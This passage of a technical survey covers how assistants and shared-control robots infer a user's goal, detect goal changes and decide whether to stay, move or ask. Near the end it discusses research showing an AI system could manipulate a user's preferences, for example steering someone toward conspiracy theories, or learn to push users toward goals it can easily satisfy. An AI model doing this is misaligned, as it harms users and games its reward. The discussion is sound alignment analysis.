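In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) turned this observer into an assistant called CLIPS. It infers the person's goal from their movements and instructions, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that remain possible.

An assistant also has to avoid treating its own behaviour as evidence of what the person wants. If it assumes that both partners are following the person's plan, it will take its own inaction as a sign that the person wants something that requires no help. CLIPS avoids this by updating its beliefs only on what the person does and says.

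In 30 gem problems, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74. The average was 0.55 with instructions alone and 0.31 with movements alone. The judgments of 100 people averaged 0.67 and correlated with those of CLIPS at 0.93. GPT-4V, a language model that accepts images, reached only 0.29 when asked directly, but it is several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

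In some household problems, the person gave a second instruction, such as asking for bowls after asking for plates. The instructions always served the same goal, as CLIPS assumes. CLIPS also needs a complete list of goals.

### Letting the language model keep the list

The GOOD system, described in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024), does not need a list of goals in advance. One LLM writes candidate goals in plain language, and a second scores each candidate by playing a person with that goal and computing how probable the user's message would be. One candidate is an "Unspecified Goal", for which the LLM plays a person whose goal it isn't given. If this candidate explains the message best, the system generates new ones. The Unspecified Goal is the "none of these" hypothesis for language, with a likelihood based on how people talk in general instead of on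 random steps.

Adding the unspecified goal reduced accuracy only slightly. On multiple-choice questions that tested only the scoring, the smaller of two models picked the right goal 94.4% of the time without it and 93.2% with it. The benefit of tracking goals at all is less clear. In a grocery-shopping task and a simulated household task, human raters found no significant improvement from GOOD over a version that gave an LLM the conversation and let it act. GOOD did outperform a version that kept a list of goals but asked an LLM to pick the likeliest one instead of computing likelihoods.

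*User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to infer what kind of support someone needs. The system looks for a new hypothesis when it has too few, when a proposed one explains the latest reply better than any existing one, or when it remains uncertain for too long. It then drops the least probable hypothesis if the list is full.

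The system is slow to become confident because it averages the log-probabilities of the pieces of a reply instead of adding them up. Suppose a reply has twelve pieces, each with a log-probability 0.5 higher under one need than under another. The whole reply is then about 400 times more probable under the first need, but the system gives odds of only 1.6 to 1. It also computes each belief from the latest reply, with the earlier conversation as context, and doesn't multiply in its previous belief. In this respect it resembles the last-step heuristic, H, although the language model may still use what the person said earlier.

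By contrast, *Probabilistic Modeling of Intentions in Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* (2025) starts with three to five possible intentions. Like the fixed-goal model, it multiplies the belief in each intention by the likelihood of every new observation, so old messages keep their full weight.

Computing the probability of an exact message requires access to the language model's internals, so Ma and colleagues used an openly available model for scoring. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) instead asks an LLM to rate how well each goal fits the person's actions and stated preferences. For example, someone who asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water probably wants pasta. Their system, BALI, adds and removes goals during cooking, and they report that it makes fewer mistakes than GOOD. *Structured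 LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) has the LLM first predict what a person would do under each goal, then compare the predictions with what the person did. *Where and What* (2026), which covers conversational product recommendation, reduces each message to a structured summary of the user's request so that the likelihood doesn't depend on the exact wording.

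In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026), an LLM reads a customer-service conversation and writes one plausible version of the user's underlying goal. Repeating the request gives a range of goals. As with Fu and colleagues' proposals, how often a goal appears depends on which goals the LLM treats as plausible, and may differ from how often real users have that goal.

Language models may also have a forgetting rate that nobody chose. In *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025) gave models probability problems, such as predicting rolls of dice whose odds shifted. The models' estimates resembled those of a Bayesian observer who steadily discounts old evidence, and the rate of discounting varied considerably between models. If the same happens when an LLM infers goals from a conversation, switching models could change how quickly an assistant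 adjusts to a user's new goal.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) replaces the list of goals with short programs that an LLM writes to describe an agent's behaviour, and weighs them by how well they predict the agent's actions. A program can specify when the agent will do something else, such as go to the shop if the fridge is empty, so an observer who has found the right program would expect the change.

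### One message with three explanations

Suppose someone has been using an assistant to plan a trip to Lisbon, and then asks about the weather in Porto in May. They may have decided to go to Porto instead, which would be a new request. They may be thinking of a day trip from Lisbon, which would be a detail of the old request. Or they may just be curious, perhaps because a friend lives there, and will soon return to planning the Lisbon trip, as an agent returns to its original goal after an errand.

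The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The middle column is the probability that someone would send this message under each explanation.

| Explanation | Before the message | Probability of the message | After the message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detail of the Lisbon trip | 0.80 | 0.002 | 0.43 |
| New request for a trip to Porto | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| Digression | 0.15 | 0.004 | 0.16 |

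Someone planning a trip to Porto is 15 times as likely to ask this as someone working out a detail of the Lisbon trip, but changes of plan are rare, so the two explanations end up almost equally probable. The next message usually helps to distinguish them. The second column of the table below gives that message's assumed probability under each of the three explanations, in the same order as before.

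| Next message | Assumed probabilities | Detail | New request | Digression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Is there a morning train from Lisbon?" | 0.02, 0.002, 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| "And flights there on the 12th?" | 0.0005, 0.03, 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| "Anyway, which Lisbon hotel was cheaper?" | 0.01, 0.0005, 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 0.42 |

The assistant can't tell from the hotel question whether the Porto question was a detail or a digression. But the user is still planning the Lisbon trip either way, so the assistant can be about 97% sure of the goal.

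If the assistant had never considered a trip to Porto, the question about flights would be equally improbable under the two remaining explanations. The assistant would then assign a probability of 0.73 to a detail and 0.27 to a digression, and would be certain that the user still wanted to go to Lisbon. A "none of these" hypothesis, such as Ma and colleagues' unspecified goal, is meant to catch this mistake.

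Messages can be much stronger evidence of a goal switch than steps. The question about flights is 60 times as probable under the new request as under the old one, and a user who writes "let's go to Porto instead" tells the assistant directly that the goal has changed. An assistant can also ask the user, whereas an observer watching someone cross a square usually cannot ask them.

### Which studies tested a changing goal

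Many of these systems can revise their list of possible goals during an interaction, but this doesn't mean they model a person whose goals can change. A system may add a goal that the person had all along but that was missing from its list.

| Study | List of goals | Person's goal in the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, spelling task | Grows from proposals | One fixed word |
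| Ying and colleagues | Four gems | One fixed gem |
| Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, CLIPS | Complete in advance | One fixed goal, sometimes with several instructions |
| Ma and colleagues | An LLM adds and removes goals | One fixed profile per simulated user |
| Xu and colleagues | An LLM adds and replaces needs | One underlying need per simulated user |
| Fu and colleagues | An LLM proposes new lists | A series of tasks, with no measure of how quickly the robot noticed a change |

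Xu and colleagues describe users' needs as evolving, but their simulated user bases its replies on a single need that only gradually becomes clear. Fu and colleagues' model is the only one in the table that allows the goal itself to change, and it infers goals from joystick input. None of these studies therefore measured how well an observer can use language to tell a new goal from a detail of the old one.

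## How an assistant should act when the user's goal may have changed

An assistant that suspects the user's goal has changed is already in the middle of helping, so it has to decide what to do next, whereas an observer can keep watching. The best choice depends on how probable the change is and how bad each possible mistake would be. The assistant can therefore have good reason to keep working on the old goal even when it believes the user probably has a new one.

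### Stay, move or ask

Let p be the probability that the user's goal has changed, which the assistant can get from a filter like the one in the switching-goal model, M2. The assistant can stay with the old goal, move to the new one, or ask the user. Suppose the loss is 6 for staying when the goal has changed, 10 for moving when it hasn't, and 1 for asking a question that settles whether it has. Helping with the right goal has a loss of 0. The expected loss is then 6p for staying, 10(1 − p) for moving, and 1 for asking.

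| p | Stay | Move | Ask | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 9.50 | 1 | Stay |
| 0.30 | 1.80 | 7.00 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.85 | 5.10 | 1.50 | 1 | Ask |
| 0.95 | 5.70 | 0.50 | 1 | Move |

Asking is cheaper than staying once p exceeds 1/6, or about 0.17, and cheaper than moving as long as p is below 0.90. More generally, the assistant should ask when

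c/S < p < 1 − c/M

where c is the cost of the question, S the cost of wrongly staying and M the cost of wrongly moving. An assistant that can't ask should stay until p reaches 0.625. A question is most valuable at that point, where it saves 2.75. If it cost more than 3.75, it would never be worth asking.

Users sometimes misread a question or dismiss it without thinking. If one answer in ten is wrong, the assistant should ask only when p is between about 0.31 and 0.83, because a question now incurs a loss of 1 and still leaves some risk of a mistake.

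The rule also makes an assistant interrupt users too often if it overestimates how often they change goals. Just after a correct answer, p is 0, but it rises again with each action because the user may change goals again. With two possible goals and a 0.1 chance of a change per action, p passes 0.17 after two uninformative actions, and the assistant asks again. With a 0.01 chance, this takes 21 uninformative actions.

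Asking the user can be worthwhile even when the goal has almost certainly changed. Suppose the probability of a change, p, is 0.95, but the new goal is equally likely to be either of two tasks. If helping with the wrong new task also carries a loss of 10, switching to one of them has an expected loss of 5.25. The assistant should ask which task the user wants.

### A user who opens another document

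Suppose someone asks an assistant for help with a report and then begins editing a budget. They may have moved on to the budget, or they may be correcting a figure that the report cites. An assistant that misses a switch in goals will keep suggesting changes to a report the user has put aside, while one that wrongly infers a switch will abandon the report and start altering a budget the user otherwise wanted to leave as it was.

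Suppose the assistant assigned a probability of 0.1 to a new task before it saw any edits, and each edit to the budget is four times as probable under a new task as under the old one. Then p is 0.31 after one edit, 0.64 after two, 0.88 after three and 0.97 after four. With the losses above, the assistant should ask after the first edit. If it can't ask, it should move after the second.

If the user were updating a whole table for the report, p would rise too fast, because all those edits would have a single cause. The content of the edits may be more informative than their number. Correcting a figure that appears in the report suggests that the user is still on the old task, while adding a new section to the budget suggests a new one.

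The losses also vary between users and documents. If colleagues rely on the budget and wrongly moving would incur a loss of 50, the assistant should ask if p is below 0.98.

### Waiting, and help that suits both goals

The assistant may be able to do something useful under either goal, such as checking that the figures in the two documents agree. This is less useful than full help with the right document, so suppose its loss is 0.5 whichever goal the user has. It is then the best choice when p is between about 0.08 and 0.95, and its loss is always lower than that of asking a question. But it doesn't show which goal the user has, so the assistant faces the same choice again at the next edit.

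Mistakes do less harm when the assistant's help is easy to reverse. If the assistant marks its changes to the budget as suggestions, the user can reject them with a click, and the loss from wrongly moving might be 2 instead of 10. The assistant should then ask only when p is between 0.17 and 0.50, and move when p is higher.

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that assembles parts with a person and can reverse its response to a misread intention. The robot normally works by itself, but it reaches out for manual guidance when it infers that the person wants to take over. It keeps checking this inference, and returns to working by itself if it infers that the person didn't want to guide it. This limits how long a false alarm lasts, but doesn't prevent false alarms.

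### Planning more than one step ahead

The rule for staying, moving or asking compares losses as though the assistant had only one decision left. A partially observable Markov decision problem (POMDP) removes this limit. It extends the MDP to cases where the decision-maker can't see the whole state. Here the hidden part is the user's goal. The assistant can help, ask or wait, and after each action it makes an observation and updates its belief. A solution specifies, for each possible belief, the action with the lowest expected total loss over the remaining steps.

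An assistant that plans ahead can sometimes do better by waiting than by asking. After the user's first edit to the budget, p is 0.31, and an assistant following the one-step rule asks a question, at a loss of 1. Suppose that waiting for another edit adds a loss of 0.1, and that the user makes that edit in the document they are working on with probability 0.8. The next edit then has a 0.62 chance of being in the report, which would lower p to 0.10 and make staying the best choice, with an expected loss of 0.6. Otherwise p rises to 0.64 and the assistant asks. Waiting has a total expected loss of about 0.85, so it is better than asking immediately.

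Planning over several edits can also favour a question that the one-step rule would never allow. Suppose the penalty is 0.5 for each edit spent helping with the wrong document and 1 for asking a question. Over a single edit, asking is never worthwhile because it can save at most 0.5. But if the probability p that the assistant is helping with the wrong document is 0.4 and the user will make twelve more edits, the expected penalty for staying with the current document is 2.4, unless the assistant discovers its mistake sooner. The question is then worth asking, as long as the user is unlikely to change goals again soon and make the answer out of date.

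Exact solutions are rarely practical, because the belief can take infinitely many values and the number of possible futures grows with each step. Real systems therefore look only a few steps ahead or use fixed rules based on confidence.

### Adjusting help to confidence

Jain and Argall (2019), in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, use fixed rules of this kind, and later researchers have used their method as a baseline. A person moves a robot arm towards one of several objects with a joystick, and the robot adds movements of its own. Help is valuable because the joystick controls only three of the arm's six directions of movement at a time, so the user has to keep switching between modes. The method works as follows:

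1. At the start, the robot gives every goal the same probability.
2. At each update, it allows for a switch as M2's filter does, with a 0.1 chance that the user has changed goals.
3. It multiplies the probability of each goal by two likelihoods. One is higher for goals closer to the arm. The other uses the softmax rule, and is higher for goals that fit the user's joystick commands.
4. It computes its confidence, which is the probability of the most probable goal minus that of the next most probable.
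5. It blends the user's command with its own. It contributes nothing when its confidence is 0.3 or less, and at most 70% of the movement when its confidence is above 0.9.

In the earlier example of five steps towards A and then two towards B, which has the same switch rate, confidence is 0.93 after the fifth step, so the robot would give its maximum help towards A. After one step towards B, confidence falls to 0.26 and the user would have full control. After the second step, it is 0.45 in favour of B, and the robot would start helping with the new goal.

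With two goals, the robot doesn't help while its belief in either is between 0.35 and 0.65. This range serves the same purpose as the range in which an assistant should ask, but Jain and Argall didn't derive it from how harmful each of the two mistakes would be. The range is symmetrical, so the robot needs no more evidence to start helping with a new goal than to resume helping with the old one. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) avoids fixed cut-offs by continuously adjusting the robot's share of control based on entropy, which measures how evenly the belief is spread over all the goals.

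Jain and Argall tested their method with 12 people who had never used a robot arm. The participants watched the arm replay 30 recorded movements, eight of which included a change of goal, and named the goal or said "not sure". They revised their answers quickly when the goal changed, but made more wrong guesses than when it stayed the same. The full method was right more often than the participants, who tended to say they were unsure when the evidence was weak.

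The participants then controlled the arm themselves. In one extra trial for each of four tasks, they changed goals partway and pressed a button when they did. Jain and Argall compared their filter with a method that assumes a fixed goal and one that uses only the arm's current distance from each object. After a change, the fixed-goal method often gave a high probability to the wrong goal, and the filter's probabilities were significantly better (p < 0.01). With the filter, assistance also started later in trials with a change than in the others.

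People finished faster with help than without it, and faster still when the robot used their joystick commands as well as the distances. But they always did the unassisted trials first, then those using distance alone, then those using both. They were all beginners, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

### Deciding which past actions still count

When a cook switches goals, work done for the old goal may be useful for the new one. Vegetables chopped for a stew, for example, can go into a salad. An assistant that gives older actions less and less weight will lose track of the vegetables, while one that gives every action full weight will infer the current goal partly from actions that no longer matter.

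*I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a cooking robot that takes turns with a person. The robot has a list of recipes and many possible orders for their steps. It tracks up to three subsets of the person's past actions, each a guess about which actions still matter.

1. After each new action, the robot adds that action to every subset.
2. It checks whether each subset could belong to someone following one recipe. If at least one passes, the robot assumes that the goal hasn't changed.
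3. If none passes, the robot declares a switch.
4. It then looks for past actions that fit a recipe together with the latest one. It drops the most specialised actions first, because an action that many recipes share is more likely to remain useful.
5. It keeps up to three subsets that pass the check and uses them to plan its next action.

Suppose someone has fetched lettuce and tomatoes, then picks up chocolate. If no recipe contains all three, the robot concludes that the person's goal has changed. It may then keep whichever earlier ingredient appears in a recipe with chocolate.

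This check tests only whether a subset of actions fits a recipe. It doesn't account for how unusual the actions are for that recipe or how likely the person is to make mistakes. The robot uses probabilities to predict which recipe the person is following, but not to decide whether the goal has changed. One wrong ingredient can therefore trigger a false alarm. The robot can also miss a real switch for as long as all the actions still fit one recipe.

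With a probabilistic check such as M2's filter, an assistant could wait for a second odd action, and it would have the p it needs for the rule for staying, moving or asking. The logical check gives only a yes or a no, so an assistant can't use it to judge when a question would be worthwhile.

### Leading the person to reveal the goal

After a switch, the robot chooses actions that help the person and make their next action more informative. It scores each possible action by how many plausible goals it would serve.

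Suppose the person has fetched berries and wants either a smoothie or a parfait. Both need yogurt, only the smoothie needs the blender, and only the parfait needs oatmeal. Fetching yogurt scores 2 and the other two actions score 1 each, so the robot fetches the yogurt. No one can repeat an action in this game, so the person must next do something that only one recipe needs, which reveals the goal. If the robot had fetched the oatmeal, the person might have fetched the yogurt next, which would not have revealed the goal.

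The robot can therefore gather information and be useful at the same time by doing the shared work, whereas asking a question would interrupt the person. To find such actions, the robot looks three actions ahead from each subset it is tracking and considers the five most likely actions at each point. It adds up the scores for its own turns only. If it also counted the person's turns, it would favour plans in which the person does the shared work, which reveals little about their goal.

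*Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) applies a similar idea, inverse legibility, to shared control. A robot's movement is legible if a person can tell the robot's goal from it. Inverse legibility means that the robot's help leads the person to give commands that reveal their own goal. For example, if two cups stand one behind the other, a forward push on the joystick could be aimed at either cup. If the robot first moves the arm to one side, the direction of the next push shows which cup the person wants.

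### Testing the method on simulated cooks

Ghose and colleagues tested their robot mainly in simulation. With 30 recipes, there are 30 × 29 = 870 ways to start one and switch to another. The researchers ran each pair three times with three kinds of simulated person: one who kept the same goal, one who switched once at a random point, and one who switched once and had a 10% chance of a mistake at each step. They used four measures:

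- how many steps after the switch the robot first guessed the new goal
- how far through the task it made its last wrong guess
- how many extra steps the pair needed to finish
- how often the robot's guess was right

A robot's last wrong guess is more informative than its first right one, because the robot can guess the new goal by luck and then switch to a wrong one.

When the goal changed, the new method did better than a version of Jain and Argall's filter on all four measures, with and without mistakes. Two methods designed for fixed goals handled switches poorly, although they too are meant to make the person reveal the goal. When the goal stayed the same, the new method and the filter both made their last wrong guess about halfway through.

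The method and the filter differ in how they retain information about past actions, predict the recipe and select actions, so it is hard to say which part of the method was responsible. This version of the filter also assumes that people always act optimally for their current goal, which puts it at a disadvantage with simulated people who make mistakes. Jain and Argall's original filter allows for noise.

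The results also don't include a false-alarm rate for the plausibility check. A task took about 29 steps, so the person took about 14 of them. At a 10% error rate, the person would make 1.4 mistakes per task on average but switch goals only once. A robot that treated every odd action as a switch would therefore be wrong more often than right. Even with the check, some mistakes would fit a recipe and pass as switches.

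In the only physical trial, one of the researchers started a berry smoothie and changed to a fruit parfait. The robot fetched yogurt and a glass, and detected the switch when the researcher put the yogurt in the glass instead of the blender. The filter had trouble identifying the new goal until the last step. The researcher made no mistakes and performed the same revealing action at the same moment in both runs. The trial shows that the method can run on a real robot, but gives little evidence of how well it would work with someone who doesn't know how it operates.

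The method also needs every goal and a large set of possible plans in advance, and it assumes strict turn-taking, so neither partner can wait. A cook who invents a dish or pauses to think would break these assumptions. The robot took 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action.

### People who change goals while sharing control

Tests with less predictable users show how an assistant's help can hinder them. In *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), twelve people used a robot arm to reach for one of three objects on a desk. They either kept their goal, switched once, or went back and forth between two objects. They switched when they heard a sound, rather than by their own choice.

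People were faster with standard assistance than with no assistance. But it did not bring their commands closer to the robot's, and when people went back and forth, the two sets of commands differed more than they did without assistance. The study's formula for updating the robot's belief has no term for a change of goal, so these results may be partly due to a weakness of the fixed-goal model, M1, and not of assistance in general.

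Chen and colleagues also tested a version that lets users feel what the robot has inferred. When the robot is unsure, the arm moves most easily in the direction of its best guess. When the robot is confident, the arm pulls gently in that direction. This reduced disagreement and made people faster, and ten of the twelve preferred it. It works somewhat like continuously asking the user about the goal, because a user who feels resistance knows that the robot may have inferred the wrong one and can push back.

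An assistant that gives more help as its confidence rises can fail badly when it is confident about the wrong goal. In *Robot Trajectron V2*, Song, Du and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant with a monkey that steered a virtual robot through a brain implant. The target moved when the robot was about halfway there. Over 1,786 trials, the monkey reached the target 67.4% of the time with help and 79.7% without it. When the monkey changed course late, the assistant was often already confident about the old target and overrode the monkey's commands.

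When the target stayed put and an obstacle appeared on the way, the same assistant had raised that monkey's success rate from 57.1% to 79.4%. If both results held in a single task, help would raise the overall success rate as long as the target moved in fewer than about 64% of trials. An assistant tested mostly on fixed goals could therefore have a good average success rate even if it regularly prevented users from changing their minds.

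A confidence threshold doesn't prevent an assistant from helping with the wrong goal. Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Free Runtime Measurement of Task-Relevant Information*, examined a Bayesian estimator of a robot operator's goal. In one scenario, the estimator rated the wrong goal most likely at the start of all 60 periods they analysed, and in 42 of them it gave that goal a probability above 0.70. In those 42 periods, the wrong goal's probability was at least 0.40 higher than the next goal's, so a robot using Jain and Argall's threshold would have started helping with the wrong goal. The estimator's probability for the true goal later rose from 0.14 to 0.97.

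Meanwhile, the operator and the robot may keep overriding each other's commands, a cycle that *A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) attributes to the operator having no way to communicate the goal. In the household study by Fu and colleagues, users complained that CASPER, which commits to a single guess, "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal." They also said that SAPS often resisted their inputs, even though they had told it their goal aloud. Telling the robot the goal is evidently not enough if it then holds the user to that goal too firmly.

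How much a delay in detecting a change matters depends on the task. *Belief Dynamics for Detecting Behavioral Shifts in Safe Collaborative Manipulation* (Naik, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated two robot arms sharing a workspace, one of which suddenly changed its behaviour, for example from helping to blocking. The detection methods caught between 30% and 86% of the changes within three steps (0.15 seconds) and every change within five. Detection reduced collisions from 2.34 to 1.11 per run on average, and in this task the slower methods did about as well as the faster ones.

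These detection rates don't measure false alarms, since a method that announced a change at every step would score 100%. Jain and Argall, Chen and colleagues, and Song and colleagues report delays, disagreement or success, but no separate rates of missed switches and false alarms. An assistant's designers need both rates. Suppose one assistant misses 20% of switches and raises a false alarm in 5% of cases without one, while another misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 20%. If half of all cases involve a switch, both are right 87.5% of the time. But if the penalty is 6 for wrongly staying with the old goal and 10 for wrongly moving to a new one, the average penalty is 0.85 for the first assistant and 1.15 for the second.

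### Changes of goal in conversation

When a user tells a conversational assistant that they have changed their mind, p should be close to 1. The assistant can still fail if parts of the old request continue to affect what it does.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, call this failure intent drift. They turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user revises or withdraws parts of the request. Over 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the conversations contained more outdated information. All eight models they tested fully solved a task less often when they had to piece it together from a changing conversation than when they received the same final task in one message. A system that first writes down which requirements still apply raised the average score on another set of tasks from 0.367 to 0.467.

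*When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) finds similar problems in agents that carry out tasks on websites when the user interrupts to add to the request, revise it or withdraw part of it. Six language models often continued with outdated assumptions and had trouble reconciling the new request with what they had already done on the site, such as putting an item in a shopping basket. An assistant that moves to a new goal may therefore have to undo some of its earlier work as well as change its plan.

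*AgentChangeBench* (2025) measures how quickly customer-service agents recover when the user's goal changes, and how much work they repeat. Its 315 tasks cover banking, shopping and air travel. Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered fastest, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did poorly in banking. The paper also found that models with similar overall success can differ in how they recover, which is more useful now than the ranking because newer models have replaced these two models.

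All three benchmarks use scripted changes instead of live users. They test an assistant's ability to act on a change more directly than its ability to infer one from hints. A real user may never announce that the Lisbon trip is cancelled, or may do so only after several confusing replies. The benchmarks also can't measure how much repeated requests for confirmation would annoy users.

### When the assistant causes the change

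In M2, the chance of a goal switch doesn't depend on what anyone else does. But an assistant can influence the user's goals through what it suggests, what it makes easy, and the order in which it does things. It may then correctly infer a goal change that it caused.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this problem with a dynamic reward MDP, a model in which how a person values an outcome depends on their current state of mind, and the AI system's actions can change that state. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to want them if a system showed him one. The first scores −100 by his present values and each later one scores +100 by his new values, so the total is positive from the third one on. A system that maximises the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will therefore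 turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans far enough ahead.

Judging everything by the user's original values is also risky. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories, a system that keeps to his initial values will keep showing him these theories and may prevent a change that would have been good for him. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system so cautious that it often does nothing.

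This affects the penalties in the rule for staying, moving or asking. A user who has abandoned a report for an easier task may be glad that the assistant moved on, but an hour earlier might have wanted it to press them to finish. It is unclear whose judgement the figures of 6 and 10 reflect. An assistant that learns from ratings could also learn to steer users towards goals it can easily satisfy, because that is easier than helping with the ones they started with.

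The assistant's influence on the user also distorts the evidence about the user's goal. Suppose p is 0.5 and the assistant starts working on the new goal. A user who wants the new goal will go along with this 90% of the time. A user who still wants the old goal might go along 40% of the time, because objecting is a nuisance. The user's acceptance then raises p to 0.69, and the assistant should still ask. If the assistant assumes that users with the old goal would accept only 5% of the time, it will put p at 0.95 and continue without asking.

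Actions that reveal a goal can also change it. Ghose and colleagues illustrate their method with a guide robot that leads a pedestrian to junctions where their choice of street will reveal their destination. If the pedestrian turns towards an unexpected café, the robot infers a goal switch. But the pedestrian may want coffee only because the robot's route went past the café. The cooking simulations couldn't show this kind of influence, because the simulated people chose their new recipe at random, whatever the robot did.

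One reply is that influence isn't always harmful. Ghose and colleagues cite robots designed to guide people towards safer goals, and Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematical structure can describe both harmful influence and a change most people would welcome. An assistant that avoided all influence could hardly make a suggestion. Carroll and colleagues are also cautiously optimistic because people help friends whose preferences change, even without a theory of which preferences should count. They suggest that AI assistants could make similarly acceptable trade-offs, but this hope rests on an analogy, and an assistant may have much more opportunity to influence someone than a friend does.

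Designers could at least measure how much an assistant influences users. The guide robot could choose at random between two equally good routes, only one of which passes the café. If 8% of pedestrians led past the café stopped for coffee, and 1% of those led the other way made a detour for it, the route would account for about seven in eight of the stops in the first group.
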